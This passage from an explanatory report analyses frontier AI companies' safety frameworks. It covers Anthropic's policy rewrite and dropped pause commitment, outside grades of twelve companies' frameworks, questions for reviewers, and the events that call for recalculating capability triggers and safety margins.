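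Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks for a strong argument for safety instead of a fixed list. It also argues that stopping while rivals carry on could do harm, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. GovAI adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. That problem affects every trigger with an expensive response, and it is a good argument for letting somebody outside the company decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

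Critics of the rewrite answer that a promise to pause had value even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model would have neither effect. Other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own. Critics had already complained in 2024 that Anthropic was replacing measurable thresholds with descriptions, which are easier to reinterpret as models improve.

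GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first but became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used an exception for cases where rivals lacked similar safeguards, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They value the risk reports, which also cover some models used only internally, but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

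Honesty about the pause is valuable, but Anthropic's 2023 buffer relied on a pause to allow time to build safeguards. A company that drops a commitment to pause therefore needs lower triggers, even if nothing else has changed.

Comparisons with rivals can have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework both allowed the company to consider how much risk it would add to the risk competitors already posed. A company can then leave its trigger unchanged and still decide not to respond when a model passes it. Under Anthropic's new policy, if the decision to go ahead rests partly on such a comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, which at least leaves a record of who accepted the argument.

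### How outsiders grade the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives the results most relevant to a margin.

| What the researchers graded | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | Anthropic, 34% | Median of 18% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | OpenAI, 28% | Median of 17% |
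| Defining how much risk is tolerable | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
| Showing that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk tolerable | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%; six companies at 10% or below |
| Stating how often to test | Anthropic, 100% | Naver 90%; seven companies at 10% or below |

The companies do worst at analyzing and evaluating risk, which a margin depends on. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39 percent in this area, compared with 75 percent for governance. The researchers suggest that companies could copy good governance from banks or nuclear operators, whereas some of the methods needed to analyze AI risk may not exist yet. Even Google DeepMind's 50 percent reflects its reasons for matching certain abilities with certain levels of security, not the size of a margin.

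These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. The grades also involve judgment, and other graders have ranked the companies differently. SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

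The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic earned full marks for test frequency with its May 2025 policy, but the 2026 rewrite removed the interval. xAI removed its thresholds between a draft and the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. That doesn't prove xAI removed them for this reason, but unless a company publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped a threshold for being badly designed or for being inconvenient.

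### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to approve or criticize a margin can learn most of what matters from the answers to these questions:

1. Which number is the trigger, which is the unsafe level, and what will the company do at each?
2. Which safeguards does the unsafe level assume, and who has tried to defeat them?
3. On what dates did the last few rounds of tests begin and end, and how long was the longest gap?
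4. How long did the company's last major safeguard take, from the decision to the day it worked?
5. Was the model's score still rising when the testers stopped adding computing power, tools or attempts?
6. What did the company forecast a year ago, and what happened?
7. Does the calculation include the company's unreleased models?
8. Has the company counted any uncertainty twice or left one out?
9. What chance of overshoot did the company accept, and did anyone who would suffer the harm have a say?
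10. What result would make the company stop, and how would an outsider learn of it?

A reviewer should then replace the input that looks weakest with a less favorable value and recalculate the trigger. If the company's models are still below the new trigger, the disagreement can wait. If they are above it, the reviewer and the company should spend their time on that input.

A reviewer may also need to look beyond Anthropic's best-known policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to find the margin the company reports to the AI Office. That policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

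### When to reopen the margin

The Code requires a company to reassess its framework at least every 12 months and, with some exceptions, to update the report on its most capable models every six months. The time horizon doubles 1.5 times in six months at the central pace and three times at the fast pace. Scheduled reviews are therefore too slow on their own, and the Code also requires an update when events seriously undermine the justification. The table adds some events that matter specifically for a margin.

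| Event | What to recalculate |
|---|---|
| A new model gains more than the scenarios allow | Growth, jumps and the weight on the fast case |
| AI takes over much more of the company's own research | The weight on the fast case |
| New tools or more computing power raise an existing model's score | The elicitation gap, and whether the model has passed the trigger |
| Researchers find a flaw in the tests or develop much better ones | Test error, including for past results |
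| Somebody defeats a safeguard, or a serious incident or near miss occurs | The unsafe level |
| The company plans to publish a model's weights or use the model in a new way | The unsafe level for that use |
| A safeguard project falls behind, or the company gives up a planned pause | The lead time |

One event can change several entries. Suppose the developer's model has a time horizon of one hour, and a new software tool raises it to 2.5 hours without further training. The model has passed the 1.4-hour trigger, so the response has to begin. The tool also added 1.3 doublings, but the developer had allowed only one for everything its tests might miss. If the developer raises that allowance to 1.3, the trigger for its next model falls to about 70 minutes.

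Each revision needs a date, a reason and a copy of the version it replaces. Lowering a trigger should also be easier than raising it. A developer can lower a trigger the same day it decides to, and correct the change later if it was too cautious. It should get an outside review before raising a trigger, and should not raise one while a model about to cross the trigger awaits release.
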